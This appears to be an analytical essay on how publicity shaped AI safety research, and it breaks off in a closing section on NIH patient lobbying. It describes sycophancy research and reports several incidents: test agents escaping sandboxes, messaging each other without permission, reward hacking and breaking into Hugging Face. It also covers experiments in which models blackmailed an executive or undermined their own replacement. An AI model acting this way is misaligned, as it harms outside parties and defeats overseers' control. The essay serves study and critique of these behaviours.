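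These figures may exaggerate how little the companies studied such problems. The sample leaves out unpublished research and system cards, the reports in which companies describe their tests of a new model. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to avoid helping competitors, so fewer papers don't necessarily mean less research. The categories are also crude. Each paper could have only one, and several papers on flattery ended up under alignment. The keyword search finds those papers, but it also counts papers about AI systems that cheat at their tasks.

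Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, but counting papers can't confirm either cause. They also recommend using lawsuits to judge which research is most urgent, which would give harmed members of the public some say over the agenda. Their sample is a useful baseline because it ends a few weeks before the pressure over chatbots' effects on users became much heavier.

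### Flattery, delusions and harm to young people

| Date | Event | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | Anthropic researchers report that models repeat users' opinions back to them | Research |
| October 2023 | An Anthropic team tests five AI assistants for flattery | Research |
| August 2024 | OpenAI says it will study emotional reliance on its GPT-4o model | Research plan |
| October 2024 | A Florida mother sues the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide | Lawsuit |
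| March 2025 | OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab publish studies of emotional reliance | Research |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws a flattering version of GPT-4o | Product change |
| June 2025 | The New York Times reports on users whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged | Press |
| July 2025 | OpenAI says it has hired a psychiatrist | New staff |
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | Lawsuit |
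| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls | Product change |
| October 2025 | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of a mental health crisis | Research and product change |
| Late 2025 | OpenAI offers up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health | Outside grants |
| June 2026 | Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Product change |
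| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | Lawsuit |

Research on flattery began well before the publicity. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five AI assistants on four kinds of task and found that all of them flattered users. It traced part of the problem to training, which makes answers that people rate highly more likely, but people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Flattery was therefore a small, measurable example of misalignment, which is probably why alignment researchers studied it when few newspapers were covering it.

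OpenAI's interest in emotional reliance also predates the lawsuits. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, which could hold spoken conversations, OpenAI noted that some testers had talked as if they had formed a bond with the model, and it planned to study this further. The Character.AI lawsuit came two months later. (Films and newspapers had covered love affairs with machines for years, so the researchers weren't cut off from public interest.)

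One of the March 2025 studies, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used software to scan more than 3 million conversations for emotional content and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), was a trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers hadn't assigned the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also included only adults, so it can't show how chatbots affect teenagers.

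A month later OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was so eager to please that users posted mocking screenshots, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then admitted that its release process had no test for flattery and didn't include its ongoing research on emotional reliance. It promised to add tests for flattery. This is the clearest effect of public embarrassment in the sequence, because the company began using existing research when deciding what to release.

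Publicity probably had more influence on research into delusions and suicide. After the Times report and the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to people in crisis. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Among about 800 million weekly users, those shares would be roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers, although the clinicians who graded the answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. These figures don't show whether ChatGPT makes people ill or whether people who are already ill turn to it.

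The $2 million for outside research could help answer that. It is about 0.5% of what Coefficient alone gave to AI safety in 2025, and it comes from a company with a financial interest in the results.

Universities can study some of these questions without a company's help. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, but they rated those answers as better and trusted them more. A company that trains its chatbot on users' approval therefore has a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

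Other questions need data that only the companies hold. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Sharma had led the 2023 study of flattery, so Sharma's long-standing interest may have motivated this project as much as the news did.

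Most of the responses OpenAI now points to are product changes. When eight US states sued the company on 14 October 2026, its spokesman cited parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A company can add a break reminder without learning anything about why people become dependent on chatbots. It would need a study to find out whether the reminder works, and under legal pressure it may prefer not to publish a disappointing result.

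Eight states have sued OpenAI, accusing it of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general had joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. The group suing OpenAI is smaller, but the company has reason to take it seriously because Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

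The states' demands go well beyond child safety. Xinhua reports that some would restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values, which nobody currently knows how to do for a very capable system. If a court granted these demands, lawsuits that began over a threat the public easily understands would give OpenAI a legal reason to fund research on one of the field's hardest problems to explain. A court might well refuse, since the link between suicidal teenagers and self-improving models is hard to establish under consumer protection law.

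Without the publicity, companies would probably still have studied flattery and emotional reliance, because they had already started. The work on psychosis and suicide would probably have come later and on a smaller scale. OpenAI's grants and its collaboration with many clinicians followed months of damaging coverage, and the baseline study found no earlier company papers on addiction or relationships with chatbots. But ChatGPT also gained hundreds of millions of users over the same period, so its staff would have seen more people in crisis even without the press coverage.

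### When models broke into other companies' systems

The states also complained that OpenAI was producing "cyberhacking agents" (*States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, Fortune, 2026). Three months earlier, OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to look for answers to the exercises.

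Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July 2026. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. On 20 July its staff connected the alarm to the attack, and on 21 July the company announced its involvement. Just before that, OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident in which a model under test escaped its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

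OpenAI ran its own inquiry and had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its understanding. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts METR's summary, says the three investigators focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. Both reports came out on 26 August. Press scrutiny continued that day, when Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered both what OpenAI had disclosed and what it still hadn't.

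OpenAI's researchers wanted to know why the agents had gone so far, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns: cheating, refusing to give up on apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the attack. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the main model responsible.

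On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three similar incidents, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The tests came from an outside partner, which had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records its search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

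Anthropic's researchers then restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident and changed the evidence it saw. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers added hints that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may not predict what they would do in reality.

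Another experiment tested whether cheating in training leads to this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat at. In simulations, it then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats this as evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to the real incidents, but warns that such tasks are not the only cause of misalignment.

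The incidents also led to changes that were not research. Anthropic paused its outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models and built software that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and paused part of its training. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also made changes that were closer to research. It moved staff to security and alignment and began building training tasks that reward a model for stopping safely or for distrusting instructions from other agents.

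### What publicity added to the investigations

Researchers had worked on the underlying problem, called reward hacking, for a decade. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, described an AI system that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. OpenAI cites this example in its account of the Hugging Face attack.

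The companies would almost certainly have continued to study reward hacking without the July headlines, because related work was already under way. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of a model's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as broken instructions or opportunities to cheat. METR also began a joint assessment of misalignment inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that February, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

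OpenAI might not have looked as hard at these particular failures without the incident. One of its internal teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the warning didn't reach the people who could have acted on its wider implications. OpenAI began its large investigation only after agents had broken into another company. Most of the difference in response is probably due to the harm rather than the publicity, since OpenAI's inquiry began before the public knew of its involvement. OpenAI also attributes its new safeguards partly to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, which would have called for stronger protection anyway.

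The best evidence that disclosure mattered comes from Anthropic, which says OpenAI's announcement prompted its own search. One of the four incidents had gone unnoticed since January, and there is no sign that Anthropic would otherwise have looked for it that summer. But the announcement had this effect by reaching experts at another company. It didn't depend on a lay audience, and a private warning from OpenAI might have worked as well.

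Anthropic's hurry to disclose the incidents also made its first account less reliable. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had written that it believed its targets were part of the simulation. By September Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that Anthropic shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It said that rushing to publish had limited its early analysis. Anyone who read only the first announcement would have seen a problem for security engineers, though alignment researchers had at least as much to investigate.

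Publicity probably had its largest effect on who was allowed to investigate. METR had already listed 44 cases of AI agents misbehaving, and after the Hugging Face attack it called for independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks, which can be extended, to examine its records and question employees, who may share confidential information. The earlier cases had not led to a comparable outside investigation, though many were already public. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists Anthropic's own system cards as the source for 21 of them.

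A company has little reason to grant such access if nobody outside knows anything went wrong. Still, METR already had access to the companies' most capable internal models through an earlier assessment, so the incidents expanded an existing arrangement.

Some outside scrutiny was more limited. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the report itself. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed its publication, but it redacted nothing and they didn't change their conclusions. They began the review before Anthropic announced better access for independent evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

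The incidents may also have led a few researchers to leave the companies. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that Josh Engels, like Joe Benton, was leaving to do independent safety research. Benton cites the incidents as evidence that competition makes every leading company underinvest in safety, and he thinks Anthropic avoided an attack as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck.

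## How experiments are designed to be understood by non-specialists

Researchers design some AI safety experiments, called demonstration studies, at least partly to make a risk vivid to people outside the field. The best known is an Anthropic study that made headlines in 2025, in which AI models blackmailed an executive at an invented company. The break-ins of July 2026, by contrast, made news because AI agents had attacked real companies.

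### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic reported an early version in May 2025, as part of its safety tests of Claude Opus 4. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The emails it could read revealed that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. NDTV reports that Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 84% of test runs, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing Claude's values.

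On 20 June Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, described in PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*, each model played an AI agent called Alex with access to a company's email. Alex learned that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it at 5 p.m. that day and was having an affair. Nobody told Alex to blackmail Kyle, but Cheung, in *Big Tech's AI Shopping Spree*, gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then recommended it anyway.

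The researchers varied the circumstances to find out what caused this. In some versions Alex's instructions gave it a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's plans. In others the company planned to replace Alex or reduce its autonomy. The programmer Simon Willison, in his notes on the study, describes a version that combined the two by having a replacement that did not share Alex's values. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said that either a conflict of goals or a threat to the model was enough to produce harmful behaviour. When the researchers removed both, the models behaved harmlessly with a single exception. This shows that the models weren't simply blackmailing anyone whose secrets they came across.

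The blackmail scenario got most of the attention, but others tested whether models would leak confidential documents to a competitor or take actions that could lead to someone's death.

Nine months later, a member of Anthropic's alignment science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about misalignment (quoted in Willison, 2026).

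That account comes from one unnamed employee, and others involved may not share it. Researchers on the project have also described it as a stress test, a deliberate search for situations in which safety training fails. An experiment can serve both purposes, but they sometimes require different designs.

### Choosing the scenario, the options and the number

Someone explaining misalignment to a politician could say that nobody knows how a model's training will carry over to unfamiliar situations. That is accurate, but most politicians would soon forget it. An experiment in which a model threatens to tell a man's wife about his affair presents the problem as a threat that non-specialists can understand, and it is much easier to remember and retell.

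An experiment's story can also make its result seem more alarming than the underlying behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by researchers at the UK's AISI, illustrates this with a hypothetical model that is told to recommend one dessert, reads that another is better, and wavers between them. Many experiments have the same form, in which a model has two conflicting goals and sometimes follows the wrong one, but nobody would cite the dessert version as evidence that AI threatens humanity.

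In the May version, Anthropic also limited the model to two choices, blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement. The result is easy for non-specialists to understand because the model either commits blackmail or doesn't. But the experiment can't show what a model would do if it could also complain to another manager.

One outside critic rewrote the blackmail scenario to look more like ordinary office life. The staff behaved more professionally, and the company was only switching one product from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model. In 30 runs across three versions, one of which left out the affair, Opus 4 used blackmail once. In about half the runs, though, it tried to undermine the switch in other ways, such as inventing technical objections or leaking news of the affair to colleagues. The critic found this more worrying than the original result because it could more easily happen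 in real use. The behaviour changed greatly when the critic removed an instruction telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its goals. An AI that invents technical objections to its own replacement could be a serious problem for a company that relies on it, but it makes a much less striking headline than blackmail.

The figures reported to the public need just as much care. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives the highest rate for any model, but people can easily drop the "up to" when they repeat it. The 96% also applies only to a scenario that researchers had worked hard to find. In a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, Lynch wrote that he had gone through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude.

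To estimate how often a behaviour would occur in practice, we would also need to know how often the situation arises:

frequency in use = chance of the situation × chance of the behaviour in that situation

Suppose one deployment in 10 million resembles Alex's predicament. A 96% blackmail rate would then produce about one case per 10 million deployments. A model that misbehaves only 0.1% of the time, in a situation that arises once in 10,000 deployments, would cause about as many incidents. The 96% rate would make the news, but the 0.1% rate probably wouldn't. These inputs are invented, because nobody has measured how often real deployments resemble the test.

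### Lessons from ape language research

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which thrilled the press. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could use language. Funding for the field collapsed after he analysed recordings of Nim's sessions and found that trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange.

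According to the critique, AI researchers are repeating some of these mistakes. They often rely on striking anecdotes and lack proper comparison groups. They also haven't agreed on what counts as scheming, and they describe models as if they had human intentions.

The best example of an anecdote comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Many people have heard that the model hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker it was blind. It is less well known that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and had to browse the web for the model. The New York Times included the story in an article about how AI could destroy humanity. The prompts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much encouragement the model had.

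Summerfield and colleagues criticise the blackmail study by name. They note that, according to the study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. In their view, the result shows that models can behave unethically but reveals little about how inclined they are to do so. They compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, which doesn't mean he will be violent offstage.

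Some of the criticism fits the blackmail study less well. The study reported rates for many models instead of a single memorable transcript, and it included versions with no threat and no conflict of goals. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that not all of their criticisms apply to every paper. The strongest objection concerns how people interpret the blackmail rates, because the researchers chose the scenario for its ability to produce blackmail.

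The critique is also a problem for anyone trying to reach policymakers, because its authors work for a government institute. Ministers who hear about a blackmailing AI are likely to ask people like them whether to take it seriously. A vivid experiment may win a politician's interest and then lose it if the government's own specialists think the design is weak.

### What a contrived test can establish

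Defenders of the experiment accept that it was contrived. They argue that Anthropic trained Claude not to blackmail people under any circumstances, so blackmail in even one artificial scenario shows a failure of that training. Engineers would want to know about such a failure before giving a model control of a real email account. Nobody told the models to misbehave, either, unlike in a "jailbreak", where a user manipulates a model into obeying a harmful request.

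The results across a range of models strengthen this argument. Lynch tuned the prompts on Claude and was "shocked" that they also produced blackmail in other companies' models. If the prompts had exploited a quirk of Claude, they should have worked much less well on those models.

Summerfield and colleagues reply that a model capable of harm is less dangerous if it has no inclination to cause it, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. They also doubt that worst-case thinking excuses weak evidence. If a tennis player wrongly calls an opponent's serve out, we can't tell from that one call whether she cheated or made a mistake, and we would have to watch more of her matches to find out.

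I think the defenders are right that the behaviour can occur, and the critics are right about how common it is. The break-in by Claude Mythos 5 has since shown that a model can do real damage when it mistakes reality for a simulation. This makes it less reassuring to suppose that a model misbehaves only when it thinks its surroundings are fictional.

Something close to blackmail has even happened in real life. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular software library, rejected code written by an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. One incident doesn't establish how often this happens either, but it makes the invented executive seem less far-fetched.

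The follow-up study, whose authors include a researcher at AISI, presents its numbers more carefully. It aims to provide "concrete anchor points" for abstract threats, so that developers and evaluators can measure similar failures. Lynch and colleagues ran each main scenario 20 times per model and published the statistical uncertainty. A model that misbehaves in 10 of 20 runs could have a true rate from about 30% to 70%, and one that never misbehaves could still have a rate of up to 16%. The researchers warn against ranking models on this basis, and explain that they were deliberately searching for failures and had tailored some details to particular models, which would be harder to convey in a headline than a figure like "96%".

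### From the demonstration to training methods

The experiment also became a tool for technical research. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train the behaviour out of its models.

Anthropic's researchers concluded that the main cause of the blackmail was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and gave the model little guidance on how to act when it could use tools such as an email account. They think Claude treated its instructions in the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction about AI would suggest. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The critics who said the model was playing a role were therefore probably largely right, and the researchers had identified a problem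 in training that Anthropic could fix.

The researchers measured progress by averaging the results of three staged tests, which were the blackmail scenario, one about sabotaging research and one about framing someone for a crime. Most of the training experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across these tests. That figure isn't comparable with the 96% for Claude Opus 4, which is a different model and was tested only on the blackmail scenario. The table gives the results after different kinds of training. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one.

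| Training examples added | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI faces a similar dilemma and behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

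The 15% result surprised the researchers. They had trained the model on about 10,000 examples very similar to the test, in which the AI always resisted temptation, and this hardly helped. To get better examples, they told the model to think carefully about honesty, rules and human judgement while it wrote its answers, then deleted those instructions before training. The new examples also showed the model why it should refuse.

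The advice examples look nothing like the blackmail test. In one, a security specialist at a power company asks whether automated defences should be allowed to cut off more of the network without human approval, since attackers are exploiting the delay that approval causes. The AI discusses the risks and leaves the decision to the people responsible. Most of the reduction in misbehaviour came from a second pass, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave). Without that pass, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

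Kutasov and colleagues then checked the models with a separate automated assessment that covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test did not improve those results, but the model trained on advice did best on the assessment's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released to the public, on imitations of the staged tests. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

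A developer under public pressure that only wanted to stop the bad headlines could train its models on copies of the famous test and truthfully announce that they no longer blackmail anyone. The models might be nearly as dangerous as before, and the developer would have lost one way of detecting the danger. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, so their scores are weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It did not train later models on such scenarios, so their scores are more informative, though Anthropic warns that its audits can't rule out dangerous behaviour in other situations.

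In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on fiction about well-behaved AI cut the rate on the blackmail test alone from 65% to 19%, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

An experiment that Anthropic ran at least partly for politicians led to research that few politicians would ask for, on how training carries over to new situations. This research might have happened without the public attention. Blackmail was one of several problems that Anthropic found in its Claude 4 models, so the company would have had good reason to improve their training anyway.

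The test's fame has also made it less useful. Models learn from text on the internet, which now includes many descriptions of Alex and Kyle, so a new model may recognise the situation. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used models whose initial training predated the study's publication, partly to avoid this. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios, the models mostly refused, or ran out of space while apparently moving towards a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios. Researchers can use a scenario for longer if they keep it secret, but then they can't show it to non-specialists such as politicians.

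### Whether it reached policymakers

The experiment reached journalists and lawyers. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, opened a commentary with it and wrote that essentially every model tested was "willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage, and even murder". The commentary mentioned that the companies were simulated, but Summerfield and colleagues object to words like "willing" because they present a response to a staged scenario as a fact about a model's character.

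Pollsters also seem to have picked up the idea. Three months after the study, the Demand Progress poll gave blackmailing users as an example of dangerous AI. The group presumably expected people to find the example believable. We can't tell from the poll question how many respondents had heard of the experiment, or whether it had changed anyone's mind.

The blackmail experiment's influence on legislators is harder to judge. Congress became visibly alarmed in September 2026, but the immediate causes were more recent than the experiment. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, attributes the mood to warnings by Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports that lawmakers demanded information about the attack on Hugging Face. Some of them may have taken the attack more seriously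 because they had already heard about an AI that blackmailed its boss. A hearing transcript or a bill that cited the experiment would be better evidence of its influence than the timing. Even then, a senator who mentions the blackmail may only be using it to illustrate a position she already held.

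## How patient groups changed medical research budgets

US patient groups leave much better evidence of their influence than AI campaigners do. They have to disclose their lobbying, Congress puts its requests to the NIH in writing, and the NIH publishes what it spends on each disease. Researchers can therefore compare a campaign with the grants that followed it.

### How the NIH divides its money

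The NIH has 27 institutes and centres. Their directors help to draft a budget each year, and Congress decides how much money the institutes and centres get. The NIH awards most grants through open competitions, where panels of scientists rank the proposals, and fewer than a third through targeted calls.

A campaign for one disease can try to increase the whole research budget, win more money for one institute, or get the disease named in a funding call. It has much less influence over which proposals win open competitions.

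### The return on lobbying

The number of large American non-profits campaigning about diseases rose from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003. The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best studied their effects in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012). She followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007, including cancers, influenza and diabetes. Her data covered research spending by the NIH and the Department of Defense, non-profits' tax records, congressional hearings where advocates testified, and the number and characteristics of the people each disease killed.

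On average, every $1,000 of lobbying was associated with $25,000 more research money for the disease the following year. But The Dish's *The Disease Lobbies* (2013) quotes a report on the study warning that nobody could separate cause from effect. A group may lobby hardest when it expects Congress to act, and a promising discovery can prompt both lobbying and funding. Because the ratio is an average, a group that doubled its lobbying budget would not necessarily bring in 25 times the extra spending.

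Best found that advocates also changed how politicians thought about research. After activists protested against the weak early response to AIDS, the disease eventually received more research money than any other. Advocates for other diseases then complained that theirs got fewer "dollars per death". According to Medical Xpress' *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012), policymakers pressed the NIH to match funding more closely to deaths, although its officials preferred scientific criteria. The link between deaths and funding grew stronger. Politicians also came to think that research was meant to help patients with particular diseases rather than the whole population.

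Measuring research funding in dollars per death gives odd results for illnesses that disable people without killing them. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) lists NIH funding and North American deaths for 29 conditions. Depression looks very well funded by this measure because it directly caused only about 1,000 deaths. It received $335 million in 2006, or about $335,000 per death, compared with about $207,000 for AIDS and less than $1,500 for lung cancer.

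The result reverses when disease burden is measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add years lost to early death to years lived with a disability, weighted by its severity. Depression accounted for the most DALYs of the 29 conditions and was the most underfunded by that measure, receiving about $719 million less than expected for its burden. By popularising death counts, advocates therefore helped research on some diseases and hurt research on others, whether or not they meant to.

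Sympathy for patients may also have affected funding. Lung and liver cancer kill many people, but the public may blame the patients because smoking causes most lung cancer, and alcohol and hepatitis cause much liver cancer. Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?* reports that both diseases received smaller yearly increases than Best's model predicted, even after accounting for advocacy and deaths. Two diseases are weak evidence that blaming patients generally reduces funding, and scientists may have had fewer promising ideas about these two. Lung cancer has since caught up a little. Its NIH funding nearly doubled after inflation between 2008 and 2019, while breast cancer's fell by 24%.

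Patients who die quickly are at a further disadvantage because they have little time to campaign. Best gives pancreatic cancer as an example. Robert Cook-Deegan, who studied the politics of research funding, said people with lung cancer "can't come back and lobby", according to Oncology NEWS International's *Cancer Advocates Actively Influence Biomedical Funding*.

Findings on disadvantaged groups are less consistent. Healio's *Patient-led advocacy changed distribution of medical research funding* (2012) reports Best's finding that advocacy drew money away from diseases affecting women and Black people. But *Healthcare Innovation Across the Racial Divide* (Cabral, Gardenghi and colleagues, 2025), which covers 96 diseases from 2000 to 2019, found that the NIH spent more on diseases with relatively high death rates among Black Americans, and found no consistent difference in spending between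 diseases of men and women. The two studies cover different periods and address different questions, and advocacy could favour white patients even if the NIH's overall spending does not.

### From a lobbyist to a grant

Best showed that lobbying and research funding went together, but not how one might lead to the other. Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat traced that process in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (2015). They studied 955 rare diseases, including cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease, from 1998 to 2008. They listed only 52 organisations that had lobbied on research into these diseases, so most of the diseases probably had no lobbyist of their own.

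Hegde and Sampat compared each disease with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between diseases, such as how sympathetic the patients seem. When lobbying for a disease rose, Congress tended to give it more soft earmarks the next year. Doubling the lobbying was associated with about 0.17 extra earmarks, or roughly one more for every six diseases whose lobbying doubled.

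The NIH can ignore these earmarks, but it depends on Congress for its money. After an earmark, a disease tended to receive more grant money through targeted calls. The estimated link with grants from open competitions was less than a third as strong and could easily have been due to chance. Once the analysis accounted for earmarks, lobbying had no measurable separate link with grants, as we would expect if lobbying worked by persuading Congress.

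NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* puts the overall effect of lobbying at 3% to 15% of the agency's new spending on rare diseases. This is fairly small, partly because targeted calls account for less than a third of grants. However, in Hegde and Sampat's figures, grants from targeted calls averaged about $2.1 million, compared with just under $1 million for those from open competitions, so targeted calls may account for a larger share of the money than of the grants.

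Critics argue that lobbying diverts research to diseases with powerful advocates. Hegde and Sampat thought lobbying might also give politicians useful information. Groups lobbied more when their disease killed more people. Their lobbying was also more likely to coincide with a change in NIH funding when scientists had more promising leads to follow.

The number of papers on a disease is one sign of research opportunity. In 1999, scientists discovered that mutations in a single gene cause Rett syndrome, a rare disorder of brain development. Researchers published 54 papers on the syndrome in 2000 and 122 in 2001. Few politicians would notice such a change. John Porter, a former chair of the House subcommittee that oversees the NIH's budget, said that many members of Congress had "no understanding of how NIH works". A lobbyist who told them about the Rett discovery would be giving them useful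 information.

Patient groups have an incentive to report progress on their own disease but not to mention better opportunities elsewhere. NIH scientists read the same papers as these groups and might have funded the new work without a request from Congress. The more serious problem is that a rare disease may have no lobbyist to publicize a breakthrough.

### How closely funding follows disease

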